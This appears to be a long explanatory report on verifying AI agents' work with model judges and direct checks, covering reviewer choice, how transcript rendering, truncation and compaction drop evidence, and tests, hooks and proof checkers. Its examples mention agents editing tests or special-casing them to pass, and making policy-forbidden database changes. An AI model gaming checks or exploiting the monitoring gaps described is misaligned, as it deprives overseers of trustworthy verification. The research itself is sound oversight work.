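In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, Tanveer (2026) tracked how each rejection affected the final answer. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 100 olympiad mathematics problems once each and got 52 right. Three reviewers then judged the 100 solutions without the answer key: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite itself, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, and Llama-3.1-8B, which could solve almost none of the problems. After a rejection, the original model read the critique and revised its answer once. A program compared the final answers with the key.

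| Reviewer | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 52% |
| Same model | 85% | 35% | 58% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 56% | 2% | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4% | 0% | 52% |

The improvement was significant with gpt-oss-20b (p = 0.0005) but not with self-review (p = 0.146), and the difference between the two improvements was not significant (p = 0.238). Llama-3.1-8B changed no final answers, although using it doubled the number of tokens.

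Tanveer sorted the rejections by outcome. A repair turns a wrong answer into a correct one, damage does the reverse, and a miscorrection replaces one wrong answer with another.

| Result of the rejection | Same model | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Repair | 9 | 12 |
| Damage | 3 | 0 |
| No change, answer was wrong | 9 | 3 |
| No change, answer was correct | 15 | 1 |
| Miscorrection | 23 | 12 |
| All rejections | 59 | 28 |

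Self-review did little damage here, mostly because the original model kept its answer after 15 of the 18 false rejections. The three answers it changed all became wrong. In one case, the reviewer made up a geometrical objection to the correct answer, 17, and the model changed it to 7. If the model had changed all 18 to wrong answers, accuracy would have fallen to 43%.

The gap between catch rate and false-rejection rate was nearly the same for the two reviewers, at 51 points for self-review and 54 for gpt-oss-20b. They differed mainly in strictness, and which is better depends on how the verdict will be used. Self-review approved 41 answers, of which 7 (17%) were wrong, while gpt-oss-20b approved 72, of which 21 (29%) were wrong. In this experiment, approval by self-review was stronger evidence that an answer was correct, while rejection by gpt-oss-20b was a better reason to revise it.

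The comparison is less certain because reviewers saw only the last 2,000 characters of each solution, with a note that earlier steps were missing. A strict reviewer might reject a correct solution because its beginning was missing, which could have inflated the 35%.

Second, a usage limit cut off 16% of gpt-oss-20b's reviews, making them unreadable. Tanveer counted these as acceptances, so the model's true catch rate is probably higher than 56%. If all 16 solutions with unreadable reviews were wrong, the model caught 27 of the 32 wrong answers with readable reviews, or 84%.

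Third, the reviewers differed in both model family and ability. No second Gemini model took part, so we can't tell how much of gpt-oss-20b's precision came from being a different model and how much from being a better reviewer.

### Stronger from the same family, or weaker from another

When two judges have different miss rates, m₁ and m₂, the formula becomes:

P(both miss) = m₁m₂ + r × √(m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂))

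Suppose the shop's first judge misses 30% of faults. The second could be a stronger model from the same family that misses 20%, or a weaker model from another family that misses 50%. The stronger model's misses have a correlation of 0.6 with the first judge's, and the weaker model's have a correlation of 0.1. Either way, about 17% of faults get past both judges. A low correlation can make up for a much higher miss rate, but only if the weaker judge doesn't also reject much more correct work.

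*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for choosing a judge from another model family. The study tested 37 open models on nine sets of problems and measured how much higher the share of correct answers was among those the judge accepted than among all answers. This gain was generally largest when the judge came from another family and smallest when a model checked its own answers. Judges accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions were more similar to those of the model they were checking.

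Stronger reasoning models gained least from checking themselves, perhaps because they had already checked their work while solving the problem. Qwen3 models used phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of their solutions. Individual results can differ from the averages, though. In Tanveer's experiment, the gain on the same measure was 31 points for self-review and 19 for review by gpt-oss-20b.

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence that the reviewer's strength matters. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrote programs for 116 competition problems, and each model then reviewed both sets. The reviewer could not run any code, and either returned the program unchanged or rewrote it. The table gives the share of programs that passed hidden tests.

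| Writer | No review | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

GPT-5.5's review of Claude's programs fixed 3 failures and introduced 13 new ones. Claude's programs would have passed more often with no review, or with Claude reviewing its own work. GPT-5.5's programs improved most with the stronger outside reviewer, but still passed slightly less often than those Claude wrote alone. Reviewers rewrote the code, so these results reflect both how well they find faults and how well they fix them.

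A weak judge from the same family as the model it checks can even give a misleading signal. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 checked Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers to very hard exam questions. The answers it marked as reliable were right 7.1 percentage points less often than the rest. When Gemini 3.1 Pro checked GPT-5.5, the marked answers were right 27.9 points more often. Haiku probably lacked the knowledge to challenge the hardest answers, so it marked them as reliable. However, a stronger judge is not always worth the money. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4o's advantage over the small Qwen2.5-7B as a judge shrank on the easiest and hardest problems, and when the model that wrote the answers was stronger.

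A team that runs two reviews can give one to a fresh session of the same model and the other to a different model. In the experiment with 150 planted errors, Song found that one fresh review by Claude Opus 4.6 and one by GPT-5.4 together caught 56.7% of the errors, while two fresh reviews by Claude caught 42.7%. But the mixed pair did not catch significantly more than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than from the difference between the models. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much cheaper model, did no better as an outside reviewer than Claude did in a fresh session.

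Changing the model may also only change how strict the judge is. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), ten current models reviewed code written by all ten, with one wrong and one correct version for each request. Seven of the reviewers, including four Claude models, accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong versions. The other three, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 and GPT-5.6, rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. No model's rejection rate for wrong versions was more than 15 percentage points above its rate for correct ones. A team that replaced a lenient reviewer with a strict one would see many more rejections, but an approval would still be weak evidence that the code was correct.

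## How the agent's run becomes the judge's input

Using a fresh session or a different model as the judge doesn't help if the judge never receives the decisive fact. In the shop example, that fact is the transcript line with the command that ran only the pricing tests. Several programs process the transcript before the judge reads it, and any of them can drop that line. The judge will still write a fluent verdict on the remaining text.

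### From a stored run to a prompt

Information about an agent's run can be lost when the run is recorded. OpenTelemetry is a widely used standard for logging what software does. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommend logging how many tokens a model wrote, but make the messages, including tool calls, an opt-in field. If a team never turns that field on, its logs may contain the token count but not the messages.

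Someone then selects which parts of the stored run the judge will receive. A bad selection can go unnoticed because a judge may reject faulty work for reasons unrelated to the fault. Mohammadi's support-desk judge could not detect four kinds of fault when it received only the request and the final reply. It still rejected 34% to 76% of the runs with these faults, depending on the kind, but it rejected the matching correct runs just as often. Mohammadi therefore subtracts the rejection rate on the matching correct runs from the rate on the faulty runs, which leaves zero here.

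The next step, rendering, turns structured records into text. Meridian Labs' *Scanner Tools* documents how a program called Inspect Scout numbers the messages and places them in a prompt with a question. By default, Inspect Scout leaves out system messages, which often contain the rules an agent has to follow, and users can also exclude tool calls. If the shop's ban on editing refund code is in a system message, a judge given the default input can't tell that the agent broke it.

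Some pipelines use a model to extract the evidence. In one case from *EVIDENT* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate graphical interfaces, the extraction step left out the visual details of a photograph, so the later steps could not check what the agent had said about it.

Long runs may also need shortening. *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* (Phan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Huawei uses on its own agents. It shortens longer runs to fit within 50,000 characters; the longest run in the paper's tests had 360,899. Fixed rules mark each step's output as an error, a warning or, if no rule matches, "ok", and the program shortens the "ok" outputs first. But those rules alone found a problem in only 57% of failed runs on one dataset and 31% on another, so the program may shorten a decisive output early because no rule matched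 it. In one run, a customer wanted to cancel only a garden hose, but the agent cancelled the whole order, which produced no error message.

The judge found that mistake, and with GPT-5-mini the system reported a problem in 98% and 90% of the failed runs. But all the test runs were failures, so a judge that always reported a problem would have scored 100%.

Inspect Scout can instead split a long transcript into segments, ask the judge the same question about each one, and combine the answers. This keeps all the text, but the judge may miss a violation if the rule that was broken appears in a different segment.

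### What summaries leave out

When a long session nears the limit of what a model can read, the software around the agent usually has the model summarise the work so far, discards the older text and continues from the summary. Engineers call this compaction. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues studied it in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026), using tasks where agents had to rebuild an existing program but were not allowed to copy it, use the internet or base their code on the original. The summarising prompt asked the model to keep constraints, but on average the first summary left out about one of the three rules and the tenth left out about two.

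They also examined 44 real coding sessions, in which the next summary lost 6.2% of users' requests for features but 36.8% of their instructions about what to leave alone. These figures are approximate because language models identified the instructions and judged which ones the summary kept. The first judge put the overall loss at 19%, and a second put it at 24.5%.

*The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (2026) reports a steeper loss. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, 53% of safety rules survived one round of compaction and 10% survived five, even though the prompt included an instruction to keep them. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) found that summaries can also distort the state of a task.

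These studies concern what the agent can still read, but a judge that receives the same compacted conversation is missing the same information. It could confirm that the shop's agent built the requested feature but have no record of the developer's instruction not to touch refunds. Inspect Scout merges the history from before and after each compaction by default, but has a setting that passes on only the last part.

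### One delivery or many

The way a judge receives the evidence affects its verdict, even when nothing has been removed. *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on long recordings of people using desktop computers. Annotators recorded pairs of similar tasks, and the researchers created faulty cases by swapping the instructions within a pair. Judges either received the whole recording at once or used tools to open the screenshots they wanted. On the 528 hardest cases, GPT-5.5's balanced accuracy was 68.6% when it received the whole recording and 80.9% when it used tools.

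The open model Qwen 3.6 27B scored 70.4% with tools and 77.6% without them. With tools, it caught slightly more of the swapped cases (65.4% against 61.5%), but its false-rejection rate rose from 6% to 25%. The software that managed the screenshots also differed between the two methods and between the models, so the results don't isolate the effect of tools. Still, a team can't assume that a judge tested with one form of delivery will perform equally well with another.

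### A renderer that dropped every tool call

*Does the Judge See What the Evaluation Requires?* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2026) traces a rendering fault through a whole pipeline. The renderer copied the text of each message but ignored the separate tool-call field. Agents often leave the text empty and put the entire action in that field, so 53 of the 60 steps under review reached the judge blank. The other seven arrived with their text but without their tool calls.

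The pipeline's checks did not detect the missing tool calls. Every original file matched its recorded hash, a short code computed from the file's contents to show whether it has changed, because the tool calls were already missing when the hash was made. Two separately written checking programs also reported that all ten of their requirements were met.

The 60 steps came from 30 runs on customer-service and tool-use tasks. From each run, the researchers took the step where an error began and an earlier correct step, as labelled in an existing benchmark. They asked five judges to answer yes, no or "cannot decide" to whether each step was wrong. A step counted as flagged only if the judge answered yes twice. The researchers then restored the missing calls and repeated the test. The table shows how many of the 30 steps in each group the judges flagged when the input ended at the step under review.

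| Judge | Error steps, calls missing | Error steps, calls restored | Correct steps, calls missing | Correct steps, calls restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2 | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 22 | 19 | 15 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22 | 20 | 23 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8 | 21 | 7 | 9 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 21 | 19 | 17 | 7 |

Claude Opus 5 abstained both times on all 26 blank error steps and at least once on each of the 27 blank correct steps. The other four models abstained on some blank steps, but each flagged between 7 and 20 of the blank error steps and between 7 and 22 of the blank correct ones, even though they could not see the actions.

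Three judges flagged fewer error steps after the calls were restored, so a team that looked only at catch rates would have preferred the input without them. GPT-5.6-luna's catch rate fell from 73% to 67%, but its false-rejection rate fell from 77% to 23%. With the calls missing, it rejected correct steps about as often as wrong ones, so its approval of a step carried no useful information.

The pipeline was built to test whether judges recognise more errors when they can read what happened afterwards, and the omission distorted that result too. With the calls missing, Claude Opus 5 raised 15 more flags on error steps and two more on correct steps when it had later context, a difference of 13. The difference fell to two when the calls were restored. Most of the apparent benefit arose because the judge had abstained on blank steps, and the analysis counted those abstentions as unflagged steps.

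The five judges also differed in their prompts, their settings and how they received the files, so the table can't be used to rank the models. The 30 runs came from only 22 user requests, and Xia and colleagues chose this pipeline because they had already found the fault. The study therefore shows that such a fault can pass ordinary checks and change the results, but not how common such faults are.

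### Four obligations and their tests

Xia and colleagues propose four obligations for software that prepares a judge's input, each with a test that doesn't require a judge. When a test must show what the judge would have received, a small program takes the judge's place and records the file sent to it.

The rendered output must include all the required content. An engineer can test this by rendering a message that contains only a single tool call and checking that the call's name, arguments and position appear in the output. The same test should confirm that the output omits anything the judge must not see, such as the correct label.

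Each checking program has to cover all its stated requirements, and an engineer can test this by violating them one at a time. One requirement in the study was that every tool call had a result and every result had a call. When the researchers added a result without a call, both checkers accepted it, because they looked only for calls without results. The programmers had worked separately but from the same plan, and they made the same mistake, much like the students in Knight and Leveson's experiment. One checker also compared a hash of some text with a hash of the same text, so the check could never fail.

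A failed check has to stop the next stage from running. An engineer can test this by making a check fail and then trying to run that stage. In the study, the program that built the judge's input wrote a file that was missing the tool call under review, then reported an error. The next stage accepted the file anyway, because the program had also recorded a hash of the defective text.

Finally, the judge has to read exactly the bytes that were last checked. The test is whether the pipeline rejects a file that was changed after its check, which the original pipeline did not do.

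Xia and colleagues then added three controls and tested them against 19 constructed faults. Stopping after any failure blocked 11 of them. Checking the files again just before use blocked four more, and matching every result to a call blocked another three. The last fault was a leftover script that never ran. The researchers wrote these faults with knowledge of the code and tested the controls on the same 30 runs, so the controls might work less well in another pipeline.

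### The same run with parts hidden

Some systems hide parts of a run by design. A single logged action may stand for several smaller ones, or the agent may delegate work to a sub-agent and pass on only the result. *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?* (Sheshanarayana and Goli, 2026) measures verification transport, or how often a correct verdict survives such changes.

Seven models judged 2,203 items from four benchmarks on correctness, safety, planning and prompt injection. Most items were single runs, and the rest were pairs of runs to compare. The models judged each item in full and then with a marker replacing part of it, while the underlying runs stayed the same. The marker stood for a group of operations, delegated work, or the earlier history, with the most recent steps left visible.

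When operations were grouped, the judge gave a wrong verdict or no usable verdict in 31.0% of the cases it had judged correctly with the full run. The rate was 30.9% when delegated work was hidden and 20.3% when history was compacted. With grouped operations, the judge gave a wrong verdict in 13.4% of these cases and no usable verdict in 17.7%. With compacted history, the rates were 12.2% and 8.0%.

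The split depended heavily on the judging procedure. A direct judge gave its verdict straight away. An evidence-first judge had to decide whether the visible evidence was enough and abstain if it wasn't. A requesting judge could ask for one hidden part before deciding. A double-checking judge reviewed the evidence-first verdict without receiving anything new.

The two middle columns of the table show shares of initially correct verdicts when operations were grouped. The last column shows the share of correct rejections that became approvals, across all three kinds of hiding on the two benchmarks about safety and prompt injection.

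| Procedure | Became wrong | No verdict | Correct rejections that became approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 15.8% | 0.7% | 41.3% |
| Evidence-first | 10.6% | 24.0% | 29.4% |
| Requesting | 17.5% | 7.5% | 26.2% |
| Double-checking | 9.4% | 39.9% | 24.8% |

The direct judge had the fewest failures in total, but it is the most worrying for a supervisor. If it caught 60% of faulty runs with full evidence, hiding part of each run would cut that to about 35%, unless the judge also began to catch faults it had missed before. It would still return a verdict nearly every time, so nothing would alert the team to the drop.

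Counting abstentions as failures makes the evidence-first judge look worse than it is. If the decisive step is hidden, abstaining is the right response, although someone then has to find the evidence or review the run. Part of the difference also comes from the prompts, since only the evidence-first prompt told the judge to abstain when evidence was insufficient.

The judge that could request hidden evidence did so in only 37% of cases, which may explain why the option didn't prevent more failures. Double-checking did more harm than good, fixing 8.7% of the wrong or missing verdicts but spoiling 28.5% of the correct ones.

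When the researchers restored the hidden parts, 85.5% of the failed verdicts became correct again, while 5.2% of the verdicts that had stayed correct without them became wrong. In a smaller experiment with two models and two benchmarks, asking again with the same incomplete input recovered 23% to 33% of failures, so some of the original failures were due to ordinary instability. Restoring the names and order of the hidden actions recovered 34% to 54%, and restoring everything, including the actions' arguments and results, recovered 74% to 83%.

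The sample is large enough to show that hiding evidence changes verdicts across several models and tasks. However, it included none of the strongest models, and the failure rates don't measure verdicts that were wrong from the start. The markers were also simpler than the output of real systems, in which a sub-agent writes its own account of the hidden work. A false account could mislead a judge that would have been cautious if it had seen only a plain marker.

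### Whether judges notice that evidence is missing

Judges often abstain when the evidence is plainly absent. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), judges had to decide 300 claims using only evidence written for other claims. A 9-billion-parameter model still gave a verdict on 43 claims, and a 27-billion-parameter model on 21. Of the smaller model's 43 verdicts, 27 matched the reference label, so even a correct verdict doesn't prove that the judge had the evidence for it.

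Judges seem to have more trouble abstaining when they have plenty of relevant evidence but not enough to settle the question. *Not Until the Evidence Says So* (2026) gave models the evidence from official investigations into accidents and other failures. Gemini 3.8 Flash named the official cause in 84% of cases, but it also named a cause in 17 of the 41 cases that investigators had left undetermined. An agent's transcript with one missing step is more like these cases than like a set of unrelated documents.

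An abstention in a log may not come from the judge. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) distinguishes cases where the judge finds the evidence insufficient from cases where a validation rule overrides the judge's verdict, because both appear in the results as "insufficient evidence".

### Bad reasoning or missing evidence

When a judge approves faulty work, engineers can search the exact text it received for the fact that would have revealed the fault. If that fact is in the stored run but not in the judge's text, the step that prepared the input left it out, and a stronger model won't fix the problem. If the judge did receive the fact, the engineers should look at its instructions, its ability, or the amount of other text around the fact.

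Both causes can be present at once. Letting Mohammadi's judge read every step, while still asking it to judge only the reply, raised the gap between its two rejection rates from zero to 69 percentage points. Telling it to check each step produced the rest of the improvement.

Suppose the shop's judge approves the discount fix. If the renderer left the test command out of the transcript, the engineers need to repair the renderer and run the judge again. If the transcript included the command, they could tell the judge to compare the tests that ran with the full set of 140. Either change could lead the judge to reject the claim that all tests passed, though the transcript still wouldn't show that refunds are broken.

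## What a transcript cannot show, and what direct checks find

A judge that reads the whole transcript may still lack the fact that decides the case. The shop's agent never opened the refund code, so the transcript doesn't contain it, and the judge can't check whether the new pricing function breaks refunds.

### When a good and a bad outcome leave the same transcript

If a correct run and a faulty run leave the same transcript, a judge that reads only transcripts has to treat them alike. We can calculate how many errors even a perfect reader would make at least. Suppose 100 changes at the shop fall into three groups, and the transcripts within each group don't show which changes are correct and which are faulty.

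| What the transcript contains | Correct changes | Faulty changes | Fewest possible errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A failed test that the agent ignored | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 12 pricing tests, all passed | 18 | 12 | 12 |
| All 140 tests, all passed | 52 | 8 | 8 |
| All changes | 70 | 30 | 20 |

In the middle group, the best a judge can do is accept all 30 changes and be wrong about 12. If it rejected all 30, it would be wrong about 18, and if it decided at random, its average would fall somewhere in between. In general, if g is the number of correct runs that leave a certain transcript and b is the number of faulty runs that leave it, then:

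fewest possible errors = sum of min(g, b) over all transcripts

Here the sum is 20, so a judge that sees only these transcripts can be right about at most 80 of the 100 changes. A more capable model can get closer to this limit but can't exceed it. A judge that reaches the limit catches only 10 of the 30 faulty changes (33%), though it rejects no correct ones. If it also rejected the middle group, it would catch 22 faulty changes (73%), but it would reject 18 of the 70 correct ones (26%) and make 26 errors in total. A team that worries more about missed faults than false alarms might prefer that.

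Real transcripts are never identical word for word, but the limit is the same when their differences are unrelated to the fault. More evidence can lower this limit. Suppose a program runs all 140 tests on the middle group, and every faulty change fails at least one test while every correct change passes them all. The minimum then drops from 20 errors to 8, and those 8 remaining faults are in code that no test covers.

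### An evaluator that reads only the session

Claude Code's /goal judge has this limit by design because it reads only the user's condition and the conversation so far. According to Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal*, the condition can be up to 4,000 characters, and as of September 2026 the judge was Claude Haiku by default on Anthropic's service. The conversation includes the output of commands that Claude ran, so the judge sees some evidence that Claude didn't write, but it can't gather any of its own.

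Anthropic suggests adding constraints to the condition, for example that no other test file changes. The judge can enforce such a constraint only if a violation would appear in the conversation. If Claude runs a script that rewrites a test file and prints nothing, the conversation looks the same as if the file were untouched. The user can make such changes visible by requiring Claude to run a command that lists every changed file, but the list can go out of date if Claude keeps editing.

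The judge even decides whether Claude has reached a limit such as "stop after 20 turns". It bases this on the conversation, in which Claude reports how many turns it has taken, although an ordinary program could count them.

Claude Code can also run a direct check at the same point. The /goal command is a shortcut for a Stop hook, an instruction that Claude Code carries out whenever Claude finishes a turn, and a user can write a Stop hook that runs a script instead of consulting a model. Anthropic explains in its guide to hooks that such commands always run, whereas a model left to run them itself might not. A script that ran all 140 tests after every turn would detect the broken refunds regardless of what Claude had written about them.

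### Four ways to score a customer-service agent

A judge can also miss a fault that the transcript does contain. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) compared four evaluators on the benchmark tau2-bench. In this benchmark, an agent talks to a simulated customer and changes an airline's or a retailer's database under a written policy. Two agent models attempted each of 90 tasks three times under each of four conditions, for a total of 2,160 episodes.

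The first evaluator was the benchmark's own scoring, which compares the final database and the agent's actions with a stored answer. The second was a judge, GPT-4.1 mini, that read the conversation and the tool calls. The third was the same judge with the policy added to its input. The fourth was a simple rule that used no model. It failed an episode if the task called for a database change and the log recorded none, or if the log recorded a change and the task called for none.

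In one episode, a customer asked for a cancellation that the policy did not allow. The agent cancelled the reservation anyway, and the conversation ended politely. The judge passed the episode, but the database scoring and the rule both failed it.

When the judge evaluated the same episode twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with the database scoring on only 56.2% of episodes. In nearly all the disagreements, the judge was more lenient. It passed 929 of the 1,007 episodes that the database scoring failed, and failed only 17 of the 1,153 that the scoring passed. If we treat the database scoring as ground truth, the judge caught about 8% of the failed episodes and falsely rejected 1.5% of the successful ones.

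The database scoring can be wrong too, so Im and a colleague labelled 120 episodes without seeing any evaluator's verdict or the stored answers. They decided whether the agent had handled the request correctly, whether it had followed the policy, and whether it had been right to change the database or leave it alone. On the first question, the database scoring matched their labels in an estimated 82% of episodes, the rule in 77% and the judge in 58%.

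Im then gave the same 120 episodes to two stronger judges. The table shows how each judge did with the full transcript. A "forbidden change" is one the agent made when it should have made none. The "wrong decisions" include the 11 forbidden changes, along with changes that the agent failed to make or made incorrectly.

| Evaluator | Forbidden changes caught (of 11) | Wrong decisions caught (of 53) | Fully correct episodes failed (of 55) |
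|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with policy | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2 | 14 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with policy | 1 | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5 | 34 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 11 | 51 | 40 |
| Rule | 11 | 24 | 2 |
| Database scoring | 11 | 40 | 9 |

In the main experiment, GPT-4.1 mini read shortened transcripts and passed all 11 forbidden changes. It still passed 10 when it read the full text, so the shortening was not the main problem.

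The rule's perfect score on forbidden changes largely follows from how they were defined. An episode counted as a forbidden change if the annotators called the decision wrong and the agent had made a change the task did not call for, and the rule fails every episode with such a change. The wrong decisions are a fairer test, and the rule caught fewer than half of them. It can't check whether an expected change had the right content or timing, which was the problem in 25 of the 29 cases it missed. GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy caught more wrong decisions but also failed more correct episodes. Its overall agreement with the annotators did not differ significantly from the rule's.

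The rule also used information that a live service doesn't have. It used the benchmark's stored answer for each task to determine whether a change was due. Its information about the run itself came from the same kind of log that the judge read. Im suggests that a service could specify in advance which types of request should lead to a change. That would work for some requests, but an airline allows some cancellations and refuses others, so a program would have to look up the fare, the date and anything else the policy depends on.

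The transcript limit can't explain these misses. The forbidden cancellation was in the judge's input, and the annotators recognised the forbidden changes from the policy, the conversation and the recorded actions. When the two weaker judges received the policy, they had the same kind of material and still passed nearly all of the forbidden changes. GPT-5.6 Sol caught all 11 with the policy, but it also rejected 40 of the 55 fully correct episodes (73%), so its rejections were weak evidence that anything was wrong.

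Some of those 40 rejections may be less mistaken than they look, because the annotators had agreed to overlook missteps that the agent corrected before the end, and a judge given the policy may have counted them. The annotators also often disagreed about whether an agent had followed the policy (Cohen's kappa was 0.31 even after they had agreed on a common criterion). On that question, none of the four original evaluators did better than a program that always answers "compliant". All the judges were OpenAI models, and two of the three models date from April 2025, so the exact figures may not apply to other judges.

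### Why the gates did not help

Im also tested gates, which check a change before the agent makes it. Without gates, the agents made forbidden changes in 60 of 540 episodes (11.1%), and 58 of those were in the airline tasks. With gates, GPT-4.1 mini compared each proposed change with the policy. In the mildest version, the gate logged any objection and let the change go ahead. In the second, the agent could revise the change up to twice, after which the last draft went ahead. Only the third version could block a change, which it did by ending the episode.

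Even the third version did not significantly reduce forbidden changes. In the retail tasks with GPT-4.1 as the agent, there were almost no forbidden changes to prevent, and the gates seemed to do harm. By the rule's scoring, they turned 17 successes into failures and 4 failures into successes, though this difference was not significant after correction for the number of tests (p = 0.24).

One cause was that the checker, like some of the judges discussed earlier, received an incomplete record. It saw only the last 20 messages, cut to 800 characters each, and only the last 8 if the total exceeded 6,000 characters. In one episode, the status of an order began at character 950 of a tool result. The checker rejected a legitimate change to that order five times, mostly because it could not confirm the status, and the gate then ended the episode. In another, the record no longer included the messages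 in which the customer proved their identity, and the agent gave up on a legitimate request after three rejections. About 59% of retail tool results were longer than 800 characters, compared with 28% of airline ones, which fits the pattern of harm.

Im traced this fault in two episodes but did not rerun the experiment with a repaired record, so we don't know how much of the overall result it explains. The checker's limited ability is another likely cause. As a judge, the same model approved all 11 forbidden changes even with the policy in its input. A complete record might therefore have prevented the false rejections without stopping many forbidden changes.

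### Reading the application instead of the screen

The outcome of a desktop task often isn't fully visible to anyone watching the agent work. *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,000 tasks in 33 desktop applications. Each task has direct checks that read the application's state, such as the contents of a saved spreadsheet or the browser's database. People decided whether the agent had succeeded in 120 completed runs, and the paper compares their decisions with the verdicts of the direct checks and of a judge.

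The judge first read the agent's reasoning and actions to find the steps that mattered, then examined the screenshots from those steps and could request more. The direct checks matched the human verdict on 113 of the 120 tasks (94%), while the judge matched it on 95 (79%). The gap was smaller on single requirements, at 97.3% for the direct checks and 92.2% for the judge. But a task has about seven requirements on average, and an error on one of them can reverse the verdict on the whole task.

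Some of the mistakes that mislead a judge are visible but tiny. An agent might type two values into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighbouring cells, which looks almost right in a screenshot. The transcript doesn't show other mistakes, because the setting is inside a partly hidden panel or the terminal output has scrolled off the screen. A program can avoid both problems by reading the saved file or the setting directly.

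The comparison somewhat favours the direct checks. Wei and colleagues left out tasks whose success a program couldn't fully check. Before a round of repairs, the checks agreed with the human verdicts only 85.2% of the time, so more than half of their lead over the judge came from the repairs. The figures also measure only raw agreement, so they don't show how often each method missed a failure or rejected a success.

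Other researchers design tasks that leave a judge little to decide. Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) worked with more than 250 industry experts to build Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of 1,490 professional tasks. If a task can be scored only by asking a model whether the result looks correct, reviewers reject it and engineers rework it until a program can check the result. For example, "Design an RPG game with monsters" is too vague, but reproducing a particular game is acceptable because a program can give both versions the same inputs and compare their maps, characters and events.

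A minority of tasks still need a judge because they produce something visual, such as a video clip or a rendered scene. The judge answers narrow yes-or-no questions, each tied to a piece of evidence, and code combines the answers into a score. For example, if an agent must move a running cheetah into footage of another race, one question might be whether the cheetah appears in a certain frame. Many tasks also have a precondition that overrides all other criteria. If a cutting tool's path collides with something, the score is zero however accurate the rest of the part is.

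Narrow questions prevent one general impression from deciding the whole score. Judges in *Time to REFLECT* also noticed more faults when they scored one step at a time. But relying on narrow questions means the benchmark can't include work without a checkable target, such as designing a new game, even though people ask agents to do it.

### Where direct checks fail

A direct check is a program, and it can be wrong. Wei and colleagues ran an agent on 450 simple tasks and had a language model review each run alongside the direct checks. The two disagreed on 159 tasks, and in 76 of those the check was at fault. At least 17% of the tasks therefore had a faulty check, even though the programs behind the checks had already passed their own tests. This method would have missed any mistake that the model and the check both made. The researchers' automated process repaired 68 of the 76 faulty checks.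 A language model can therefore help find errors in the checks even when it is less accurate than they are.

Checks can also give the wrong result when an agent does something their author didn't foresee. Suppose a test for the discount bug expects an error message when a customer enters a code twice. If an agent makes the checkout ignore the second entry without showing a message, the checkout charges the right total but the test fails. Another agent could pass without fixing the bug by returning the error message only for the code used in the test, or by editing the test.

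In Agents' Last Exam, experts review each task's scoring to make sure it is neither impossibly strict nor too lenient. Overly strict scoring may explain why the database scoring in Im's study failed nine episodes that the annotators considered fully correct, since scoring that accepts only one stored answer would reject any other good solution.

The third weakness is that some requirements are never turned into checks. The shop's 140 tests would all pass even if the agent's repair also copied customers' card numbers into a log file, unless someone had written a test for that. Other requirements are known but hard to express in code, and Wei and colleagues set aside 17 tasks for this reason. For instance, a program can confirm that a diagram contains an arrow, but may not be able to tell whether the arrow visibly connects the right two boxes.

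An agent can break rules about how to do the work without leaving a trace in the final state. Im cites a study by Rabinovich and colleagues on the same airline tasks, in which 8% to 17% of the calls that changed the database broke the policy even when the final database matched the stored answer. For example, if an agent makes the right refund without first confirming who the customer is, the final database is still correct. The transcript is the better evidence in such cases, so a direct check of the final state can't simply replace a judge that reads the transcript.

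### What a proof checker settles

Formal proofs are the strongest case for direct checks. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, the author states a theorem formally and writes its proof in code. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from basic axioms. The check doesn't require a record of how anyone found the proof, and the kernel can check proofs that no person could read.

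Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes an extreme example. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used Claude to help prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture connected with the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. The non-profit that develops Lean ran the proof through the checker and declared full confidence in it the day after the announcement.

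The kernel determines whether a proof establishes the formal statement, but someone still has to check that the statement means what people intended. Suppose the shop's agent proves that, for every order and every discount code, entering the code twice gives the same total as entering it once. The proof covers every possible order, which 140 tests cannot do. But if staff are allowed to use a discount code twice, as in an earlier example, the agent has proved that the program breaks the shop's rule.

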